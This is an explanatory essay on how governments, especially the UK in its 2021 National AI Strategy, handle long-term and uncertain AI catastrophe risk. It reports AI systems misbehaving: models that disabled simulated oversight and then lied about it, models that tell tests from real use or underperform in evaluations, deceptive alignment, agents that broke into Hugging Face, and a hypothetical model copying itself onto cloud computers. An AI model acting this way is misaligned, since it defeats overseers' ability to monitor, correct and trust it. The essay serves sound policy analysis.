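# Long-term AI risk in national strategies: should governments fund research and plan for unlikely catastrophes?

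## What governments mean by long-term and unlikely AI risks

National strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) deal mostly with growth, skills and public services. Some also cover what officials call long-term AI risk, meaning severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's. Without an agreed estimate of how likely this harm is, governments that address it must decide whether to fund research into it, whether to draw up emergency plans, and whether to restrict the companies whose products might cause it.

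The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) committed ministers, in a sentence near its end, to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The subject had become more prominent by 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He was quoting a letter, dated the day before, from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests the most capable AI models.

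### Three meanings of "long-term"

"Long-term" can mean that a harm is far off, that it is improbable, or that its effects would last. Officials often conflate these meanings, but an actual risk can fit one without fitting the others.

Sea-level rise at the end of this century is distant, but some rise is almost certain. Engineers planning a coastal barrier mostly argue about how high the water will come, not whether it will rise. In 2021, the UK government wrote about AGI as distant in this sense, explaining that its "first focus" was on systems that already existed.

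A harm can also be near and improbable. A river might reach its once-in-a-century height next winter, although it probably won't. For AI, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports the view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a species-ending risk from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Near the bottom of that range, the disaster is much less likely than not. It would still fall within the span of a single ten-year strategy. (The figure is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has measured it.)

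Lasting harm may be neither distant nor unlikely. Some companies routinely release "open" models, which anyone can download and run. In its summary of discussions at the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park, the UK government (2023) noted that nobody can withdraw such a model after release, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

The three meanings support different policies, so a minister who calls a risk "long-term" without further explanation could be arguing for either delay or haste. If a harm is merely distant, the minister has some reason to wait, since later governments will know more and may have better tools. If it is improbable, the question is how much to spend on an event that will probably never happen. If it would be permanent, waiting looks much worse, because nobody can use lessons from the first occurrence to prevent a second.

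### Known odds and unknown odds

The word "unlikely" also needs care. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not.

Flooding is close to the first kind. A hydrologist can fit a curve to the highest river level from each year of a long record and estimate the level that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. The chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Insurers can use these estimates to set premiums, and councils can use them to decide how high to build flood walls. The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that the river will keep behaving as it has. Climate change makes the second assumption less safe, but the record still provides a starting point for the estimate.

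There are no past cases of AGI from which to estimate when it will arrive. There is a record of predictions, and the UK government observed in 2021 that since the 1950s the field's promises had stayed "about 20 years away". That record is a reason to distrust confident forecasters, but it does not help much in estimating the date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide. They found that some experts consider human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others consider it implausible. These experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Even for the period to 2030, Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible.

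A figure such as Hubinger's therefore expresses a degree of belief. Two well-informed people can look at the same evidence and give estimates of 1% and 30%, with no record of past cases to show which is closer. A government that calls AI catastrophe "unlikely", rather than "of unknown likelihood", is making a claim it can't support with frequencies, and so is anyone who calls it likely. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, used more defensible wording in a 2025 letter to Parliament when he wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of the risks from AI models.

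Research can, however, shift the line between risk and uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about having done so. Researchers can repeat such tests and count how often this happens. That measures one step that a disaster might require, but it doesn't give the probability of a disaster, because the results may not carry over to real-world conditions or to later models.

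### AGI, alignment, loss of control and frontier AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level, though definitions differ. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring "all or almost all cognitive tasks". A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so part of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive is about what counts as AGI.

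Alignment is the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities as people intend, though the developer, the user and society at large may want different things. A misaligned system behaves in ways its developers and users do not intend, and it need not be malicious or conscious to do so. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways that ordinary training can produce misalignment.

- In goal misspecification, developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.
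- In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin.

These failures are small and harmless. The 2021 sentence reflects a worry that the same kind of failure could occur in a system with broad human-level abilities, and that its developers might not notice the error or be able to correct it.

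Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for the severe version. The system must have sufficient capabilities, such as planning over long periods, evading monitoring and copying itself to new computers. It must tend to use those capabilities harmfully. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to cloud computing or an energy grid. Experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in the relevant areas.

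They also distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens even though no system has evaded it.

AGI refers to what a system can do, while loss of control refers to whether people can still direct it, though the 2021 wording makes it easy to treat the two as one event. Even if people could keep an AGI under control, they might lose control of a system well short of AGI that was strong in particular areas that matter, such as hacking. A government that watches only for AGI could miss the danger from these less capable systems.

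Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a policy for "frontier AI" written in 2023 covers different systems in 2026 even if its wording is the same.

### Routes to catastrophe

Official documents describe three main routes by which AI might cause a catastrophe, although they sort them differently.

The first is misuse. The UK government's introduction to the 2023 summit gave the examples of AI helping a bad actor with biological attacks, cyber-attacks or interference with critical systems. Some of this is already happening. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI tools in a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026. The biological risk is less certain. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in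 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to make weapons. This does not show that the models would help, and it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still holds novices back.

The simplest way AI could cause a catastrophe is by accident. AI systems invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) can do damage before anyone steps in. Most such failures are local, but they could become large because a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A fault in one model can appear at once in all the applications that rely on it.

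Loss of control is the third route, and the most contested. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 summit that was explicitly not government policy, said loss of control could become catastrophic only if AI systems were given or gained some control over systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial ones. The paper called this a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage that the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”* reproduces.

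The categories vary between documents. The summit introduction listed misuse and loss of control as the meeting's two subjects. The page introducing the discussion paper, also from the UK government, added social harms. Bengio and colleagues classify both loss of control and unreliability as malfunctions, and put "systemic" effects, such as those on jobs, in a separate category. The categories can also overlap. Someone might deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

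### What a strategy can do, and what it leaves open

A national AI strategy states a government's aims, but it does not impose legal duties on companies or guarantee funding. The UK government described its 2021 strategy as setting out "strategic intent", with detailed plans and a White Paper on regulation to follow. A government that says in its strategy that it takes a risk "seriously" may later do a great deal about that risk or nothing.

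Governments might respond to such risks in three ways. They can fund research, for example into better tests of what models can do or better methods of keeping them under control. They can make contingency plans, deciding in advance who would do what if the event happened, such as who has the authority to shut down a system or how hospitals would run without it. They can also regulate, requiring developers to do or stop doing something and penalising them if they refuse.

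The cases for research, plans and rules rest on different beliefs. Research makes sense when the odds are unknown, because part of its purpose is to narrow them. A plan can be worth having even if nobody ever learns the odds, and even if someone else is responsible for prevention. A rule requires some confidence that it would reduce the danger, and that the reduction is worth the cost to firms and their customers. Rules also meet more opposition than research grants, because a company notices a delay to its product far more than taxpayers notice a grant.

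A government may fund AI testing but decline other measures, such as binding rules or international guardrails. The United States pays for a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The UK's institute has about eight times that budget, but the funding did not come with binding rules. In December 2025, the UK government was still relying on existing sector regulators, and more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for stricter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The question was still open in September 2026, when a UK Parliament committee wrote to ministers after AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind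 ChatGPT, broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The committee asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements.

### Why markets may underfund safety

Supporters of public funding for AI safety research usually give two reasons why the public should pay for it, even though AI companies are rich and know their own products better than any official does.

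Knowledge about safety is largely a public good. One developer can use it without leaving less for others, and once it is published, others can easily use it without paying. As a hypothetical example, a method for detecting when a model hides its abilities might cost £10 million to develop and be worth £4 million to each of five developers. Together the firms would gain £20 million, so the work is worth doing, but no firm acting alone would recover its costs. They could share the cost, but each would do better if the other four paid. A firm could also develop the method and keep it secret, leaving the public exposed to the other four firms' models.

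Developers also do not bear the full cost of a disaster, because a company can lose no more than everything it has. If a firm worth £100 billion caused £1 trillion of damage, at least nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people, and the firm has no financial reason to pay to prevent that share. Bengio and colleagues add that the incentive to invest in safety is even weaker where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it is unclear how well existing liability law would handle such harms. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

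Companies do spend on safety, partly because customers dislike unreliable products. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. The case for public money is therefore weakest for everyday reliability, which buyers will pay for, and strongest for general methods that any developer could use and for rare disasters whose victims are not customers.

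Governments face a version of the same problem among themselves. If the UK pays for a safety method and publishes it, American and Chinese developers can use it for free, so every finance ministry has some reason to hope that another country will pay. The world as a whole may therefore spend too little, but the public-good argument doesn't establish how much any one country should spend.

Public bodies need access to companies' models as well as money for research. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the most capable systems are often ones that companies use internally and have not released, so outside researchers may be studying the wrong models. Governments can offer companies specialist knowledge in return. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments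 could run tests bearing on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company that hires its own biologists would still need a government's permission to see its classified information on biological weapons.

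## The argument for governing a technology before its harms appear

A government that accepts the case for public money could still let AI develop, see which harms appear, and spend on those. The argument against waiting is older than modern AI, and much of it comes from people who studied other technologies.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people rarely know about a technology's harmful effects while they can still change the technology to avoid them. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once the need is apparent, he argued, change has become slow and expensive.

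The car is a familiar example. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars off its streets, but hardly anyone could have foreseen smog or out-of-town shopping. Seventy years later the smog was obvious, but by then millions of people had chosen homes and jobs assuming they would drive. The difficulty of controlling an established technology is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how interest groups form around a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it.

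The dilemma describes a tendency that governments have sometimes escaped. They removed lead from petrol and ozone-destroying gases from refrigerators after industries had come to depend on them, though lead took decades. Officials also usually know something about a technology's risks early on. Researchers can already make AI models misbehave in laboratory tests, so officials know something about how a loss of control might begin. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to favour technologies and policies that they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasts.

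### Anticipatory governance

The political scientist David Guston took up the problem three decades later. In *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013), he defined anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He had earlier described how the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University put the idea into practice by combining three activities.

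- Foresight meant working through a range of plausible futures.
- Engagement meant bringing members of the public together to deliberate about the technology.
- Integration meant having social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside the scientists and engineers.

Unlike a forecast, which succeeds if it comes true, anticipatory governance succeeds if people can respond well to whatever happens, including events that nobody forecast. A fire brigade similarly trains crews without knowing which building will burn. For AI, a forecaster might estimate the year in which a model will be able to run a cyber-attack unaided, while someone doing foresight in Guston's sense would consider several versions of that event and ask who would notice it and what they could do. Foresight still requires some prediction, because somebody has to choose which futures to study, just as a fire brigade has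 to decide where to put its stations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has since turned the idea into advice for governments. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements: building values into the innovation process, foresight and technology assessment, engagement with stakeholders and society, adaptable regulation, and international cooperation on science and norms. Ministers welcomed the framework in Paris on 24 April 2024, according to the OECD (2024). The OECD's *Steering AI's future* then sorted existing AI initiatives under the same five headings. Foresight and engagement come from the academic version, while regulation and international cooperation give governments more to do. The five elements do not include guidance on when a government should start.

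### Four premises about AI

The argument for starting early on AI can be put as four premises.

1. Governments need years to build expertise and institutions.
2. Some of the harms that AI might cause would be irreversible.
3. Clear warning of those harms may come too late to begin preparing.
4. Building capacity early costs little compared with the harms.

If all four are true, governments should build some capacity before the harms appear. Each is easy to overstate.

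Governments build expertise slowly. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities a government would need in an AI emergency, such as containing a model that is already in use. They rated 13 of these, each at most twice, on whether a government could use them in time during an imagined crisis. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that it could not do so without preparing first. The evidence is thin because there were so few ratings, and the team did not hold strongly to the results. Lead times also seemed to depend on the threat. Existing institutions looked able to handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency at short notice, but less ready for a loss of control over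 AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to think that governments have more time to act. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations must change how they work before a new capability makes much difference. Electric power did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they make an important exception for attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology.

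The premise that harm is irreversible is true of only some AI risks. Nobody can recall a released open model or undo an extinction. But if a faulty AI system leads an agency to wrongly refuse someone a benefit, the agency can later pay what it owes with compensation, and regulators can learn from the mistake. For harms like that, it is often reasonable to wait for evidence before regulating.

The argument's least certain premise is that warning will come late. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supported this premise conditionally: if AI progress is extremely rapid and "deceptive alignment" is common (systems behave well under testing while pursuing other goals), waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for the technical work. The following year, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real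 use, which could lead testers to miss a dangerous ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings to come earlier. They argue that people will trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, and that one that took its instructions too literally would fail long before then. This argument is persuasive for clumsy failures but weaker for a system that behaves well while people are watching, although they regard deception as an engineering problem that better detection can address. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. It was a public warning well short of a catastrophe, but OpenAI itself ran the agents responsible, so gradual vetting by customers would not have caught them.

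Early capacity is cheap if it means staff, tests and emergency exercises, which cost little compared with the damage from a serious cyber-attack. They need funding every year, though, because specialists leave for better salaries and plans become outdated as models change. A licensing system for AI developers would be different because its main burden would fall on the companies and on people who would have used their products. The claim that early capacity is cheap therefore supports research and planning much better than it supports restrictions.

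### Option value and a break-even calculation

Economists can put a value on keeping choices open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain and development is permanent.

Suppose a valley is worth £60m to a developer. Left wild, it will turn out to be worth either £100m or nothing, with equal odds, and a study will show which within a year. A planner who must make a final decision today compares £60m with an average of £50m and builds. A planner who can wait will protect the valley if the study finds it is worth £100m and build otherwise, for an average of £80m, ignoring the developer's lost year. A planner who waited but learned nothing would still build, for £60m. The chance to learn before deciding is therefore worth £20m, which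 economists call the quasi-option value of waiting.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, and that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. For AI, option value can therefore support arguments for or against early regulation. Releasing an open model is hard to undo, which is a reason to test it first. But a law that drives a laboratory abroad may also be hard to reverse, so there is a case for holding off legislation. A research programme closes off very little and can give a later government choices it would not otherwise have.

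An invented example shows how much such a programme might be worth. A government can spend £100m now on research and training. If an AI catastrophe is coming, there is a 50% chance that warning will arrive in time for the government to intervene. An intervention would have a 20% chance of success without the programme and a 40% chance with it. The catastrophe would do £1,000bn of damage, and a successful intervention would prevent all of it.

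Given that the catastrophe is coming, the programme saves on average 0.5 × 0.2 × £1,000bn, or £100bn. Since it costs £0.1bn, it breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.1%. In general:

Break-even probability = cost ÷ (chance of timely warning × gain in the success rate × harm)

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The programme costs £1bn | 1% |
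| The success rate rises only to 22% | 1% |
| Warning comes in time in 10% of cases | 0.5% |
| Warning always comes in time | 0.05% |
| The harm is £100bn | 1% |
| The harm is £10,000bn | 0.01% |

No single change in the table raises the break-even probability above 1%, but the effects of several errors multiply. If the programme costs twice as much, warning comes in time half as often, the success rate rises only to 25% and the harm is £100bn, the break-even probability is 16%. Many people who support the original programme would reject it under those assumptions.

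The 50% chance of a warning "in time" should count only cases where the warning leaves enough time to use a prepared response but too little to build one. If a warning came early enough for the government to set up the programme from scratch, starting today would gain nothing. If half of the timely warnings were that early, the break-even probability would double to 0.2%. But the programme might also improve the warning itself, and raising the chance of timely warning from 50% to 60% would lower the break-even probability to about 0.07%.

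Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations that start from the probability of an AI catastrophe because they think such probabilities have no sound basis. Calculating a break-even probability avoids part of this problem, since ministers need only judge whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below it. But they still have to guess the other inputs, and nobody has measured how much £100m of research would improve a government's response. If the assumed harm is large enough, almost any programme will appear worth funding. A calculation based on lives saved has the same weakness.

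### Three objections to acting early

Acting early can also do damage. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require a developer to show that a product is safe before selling it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks of their own. Blocking an AI model might prevent a cyber-attack but also delay a medicine, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both releasing the model and blocking it.

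Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of US attempts to restrict encryption. Fearing that criminals would hide their messages, the government put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

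Supporters of early action can reply that a testing laboratory takes nothing away from people who use AI. This is a good but incomplete defense of research and planning, because officials who can identify a dangerous model will face pressure to restrict it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for government powers to keep growing unless supporters say where they would stop.

Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Some governments impose extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which may leave a capable model under the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that governments could avoid locking in premature safety measures by setting a tolerable level of risk instead. It concedes that AI risks are extremely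 hard to estimate and that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and it recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help decide which model capabilities should call for safeguards. That would make the rules easier to update, but officials would still need to know which capabilities matter.

The poor record of foresight is a harder problem. British officials spent years treating pandemic influenza as the country's leading risk, and Mengesha and colleagues say that their preparations did not account for the symptomless spread that made COVID-19 so hard to contain. American planners once based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism.

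Mengesha and colleagues propose planning for a wider range of possible crises. They take four types of threat and vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, to produce eight scenarios for each type. Planners then look for capabilities that would help in many scenarios, without ranking the scenarios by likelihood. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, though the ranking means little with so few ratings. The method can't protect against a crisis that resembles none of the scenarios, but it is still a reasonable reply to the objection, because a government can be wrong about which crisis is coming and still have prepared something useful.

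### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" offers the most developed alternative to planning around loss of control. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the real risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends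 on events that have not yet happened.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and then give them a lower priority. The asteroid is an awkward example for anyone who wants to ignore such risks, because astronomers could rule out a collision only by continuing to look. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research funding and more technical expertise in government rather than ignoring these risks, although they would direct more of the research towards questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

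Kapoor and Narayanan's general strategy is resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it wherever it comes from. They recommend, for example, better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker had used AI. To protect against cyber-attacks, they want hospitals, schools and power grids to get the kind of security testing that technology companies already use.

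Narayanan and Kapoor call many resilience policies "no regret" because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. People who fear a loss of control could support them all. The two camps disagree about how widely available AI models should be. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models and more competition, so that defenders have good tools and no single company's failure affects everyone. They accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government can't fully hedge between the two positions, because it can't withdraw a model that is already widely available.

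Resilience depends on many public bodies doing unglamorous work, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has an underwhelming record on this. It also assumes that society survives the first shock well enough to recover. Their case still supports acting early, because they warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may later have to take more onerous and less effective measures.

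### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's position as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful policies, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to those risks. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but it puts more weight on how quickly evidence arrives, which governments can influence.

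*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against demanding too much evidence before regulating. It cites the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for evidence-based policy delayed regulation and protected industry. The alarm was justified in both cases. But with the encryption controls, a government acted on its fears and later had to retreat, so history doesn't show that early regulators are usually right.

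More usefully, the paper proposes that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help identify and study AI risks, and find that the UK, the US, China and the EU, among others, could do more. Developers know how their models performed in internal tests and what went wrong in training, but much of this never reaches officials. Requiring companies to report it would cost them something, but much less than a ban, and the information would help officials judge whether stricter rules were needed. Narayanan and Kapoor also support evidence-seeking policies, despite their doubts about catastrophic misalignment.

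### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments and companies can also make "if-then commitments", which set out in advance how they will respond to a particular test result. A developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through the main steps of making a dangerous pathogen, only vetted users will have access to it until safeguards pass an independent test. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that point. Someone who thinks that no model ever will gives up little by agreeing, because the response applies only if they are wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that, apart from the expense of designing and running the tests, these commitments need not slow AI development until something triggers them.

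Their weak point is their reliance on testing. Models sometimes underperform in evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A company under commercial pressure also has reason to interpret a borderline result in its own favour. Independent testing would help with that, but it would not solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

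A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. If a government needs a year to set up a secure testing site, it should act on signs that appear at least a year before the danger, and those signs will be less certain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To stop it, a government would need to know who would detect the copying, which agency was in charge, and whether that agency could legally make the cloud company shut the machines down. Officials can answer those questions without knowing how likely the event is, but they need to do so before it happens.

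Some measures can't wait for a trigger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that certain agreements about sharing power are possible only while nobody knows who will gain most from advanced AI. Once it is clear who is ahead, the leader has much less reason to sign.

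## The UK's National AI Strategy of 2021 and what became of its promises

The UK government wrote about AGI in a national strategy 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It therefore had the early start that supporters of anticipatory governance recommend, and enough time has passed to check how officials used it.

### General AI in British policy before the strategy

In 2017 the House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), covered jobs, health data, prejudice and weapons at length, but gave only three short paragraphs to distinguishing general AI from narrow AI and setting it aside. Members defined artificial general intelligence strictly, as a machine "intellectually indistinguishable from a human being", and saw "little to no progress" towards one, citing a single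 submission from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. They wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

British officials had heard such doubts before, in 1973, when Sir James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council and doubted that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI within the twentieth century. He was right, but slow progress up to 2018 was weaker evidence about the following decade. In its 74 recommendations, the committee never asked ministers to prepare for general AI.

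The *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), published that June, contains nothing on AGI or superintelligence. The committee had wanted public funders to turn down AI researchers who could not show how they would stop others from abusing their work. The national research funding body agreed, but said its existing peer review would cover this. The committee had also asked the government to hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. In reply, ministers described their new AI bodies and a support package worth up to £0.95bn from government, industry and universities, but did not say whether they would hold a summit. The UK hosted one at Bletchley Park four years later than the committee had wanted.

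A follow-up exchange with the Lords ended in February 2021, seven months before the strategy, again without any mention of AGI. According to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers in two departments, one for culture and digital policy and the other for business, shared responsibility for AI policy, while the Cabinet Office oversaw the government's own use of AI. The Lords had asked for a Cabinet committee and a five-year AI strategy. Ministers said they were considering a similar recommendation for a national strategy from their own advisers.

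Meanwhile, people who feared an AI catastrophe were working out what to ask a government for. One of them wrote notes in 2019 and published them in 2022 as *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that could bring rapid, radical changes in human welfare or power. The notes borrow from civil nuclear safety, where somebody recognises a hazard, a named person becomes responsible for it, and research, incident records, regulation and backup defences follow.

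Some of the requests were modest. The notes asked officials to look at least 20 years ahead when assessing catastrophic risks. The national risk register then looked five years ahead. The notes also called for public money for safety research, and put the cost of matching all the technical work then under way worldwide at £3m, or 0.1% of the research councils' £3bn annual budget. They were more cautious about whether a government should acknowledge the danger. Experts disagreed about it, so it was "not clear" that acknowledging it yet would be sensible. Acknowledgement could come "further down the line", together with a named person to deal with the risk.

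By 2022 the author had doubts about much of this. Public money for AI research might make models more powerful as well as safer, so the author thought any such funding would need careful restrictions. The author also thought governments did not have to recognise existential risk explicitly, as long as their rules for today's problems would still work if extreme risks appeared. The notes stayed private until 2022, so they show what one person in this circle was thinking, but officials may never have seen them.

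The AI Council, a group of experts from industry, universities and the public sector that the government set up in 2019, called for a national AI strategy. This was the central recommendation of the 16 in its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021. The council opened with an economic case. According to its *Executive summary* (2021), AI could raise UK GDP by 10% in 2030, and the "long-term ambitions" were to make the country one of the best places to live with, work with and develop AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Council advises government to do artificial intelligence moonshots* quotes the roadmap's introduction on the need to "look to the horizon and be adaptable to disruption". That disruption could include AGI, but it could just as well mean job losses.

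The council also wanted "moonshots", large, high-risk research programmes, and gave "explainable AI" as an example. A method for explaining a model's decisions would help anyone trying to detect misalignment, but it would also help a customer understand why a bank had turned down their loan. The recommendation therefore does not show that the AI Council had AGI in mind.

Little of this explains why the strategy included a sentence about non-aligned AGI. Ministers said the AI Council and a survey of the wider field informed the strategy, but did not record who proposed the sentence.

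### What the government wrote

The National AI Strategy discusses AGI in two places. Near the start, under the heading "The longer term", ministers wrote that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They took a "firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology evolved, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and "actively direct" AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

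Directing AI is far more ambitious than watching it, because officials need some hold over the companies that build it. Most of the leading developers in 2021 were American, and London's DeepMind belonged to Google. Ministers attached no action to this part of their stance. They also confused matters by writing that AI could disrupt the world long before any system "wakes up", which implied that AGI would have to be conscious.

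The second passage, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", fills one page near the end. In its first sentence, the government says it takes seriously both the long-term risk from "non-aligned" AGI and the "unforeseeable changes" that such a system would bring to Britain and other countries.

A minister could claim to have taken AGI seriously after holding one meeting about it. The word "non-aligned" limits the sentence to an AGI that departs from human intentions. It does not cover an AGI that faithfully carries out the intentions of a hostile state, although the next paragraph of the strategy mentions "bad actors".

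The word "unforeseeable" is more problematic because, two paragraphs later, the government promised to "accurately assess" long-term AI risks. Nobody can accurately assess changes that nobody can foresee. Officials can assess some parts of a risk without foreseeing its consequences, for example by testing whether models are becoming better at evading oversight, but the government did not explain which parts it meant to measure.

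The page also leaves out most of what a finance ministry or an auditor would look for.

The strategy includes no money for work on AGI. Ministers gave many figures for other spending, from £2.3bn of public investment in AI since 2014 to £1m for research on sharing data.

It contains no deadline either. In the earlier summary of actions, ministers gave themselves six months to set up "horizon scanning" (looking systematically for early signs of change) to make the government more aware of AI safety, but they placed work on catastrophic risks under "next 12 months and beyond", which has no end date.

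Ministers gave no probability for the risk, which is defensible because nobody had a sound basis for one. They could still have said what evidence would increase their concern, such as a particular result in a model test, but they did not.

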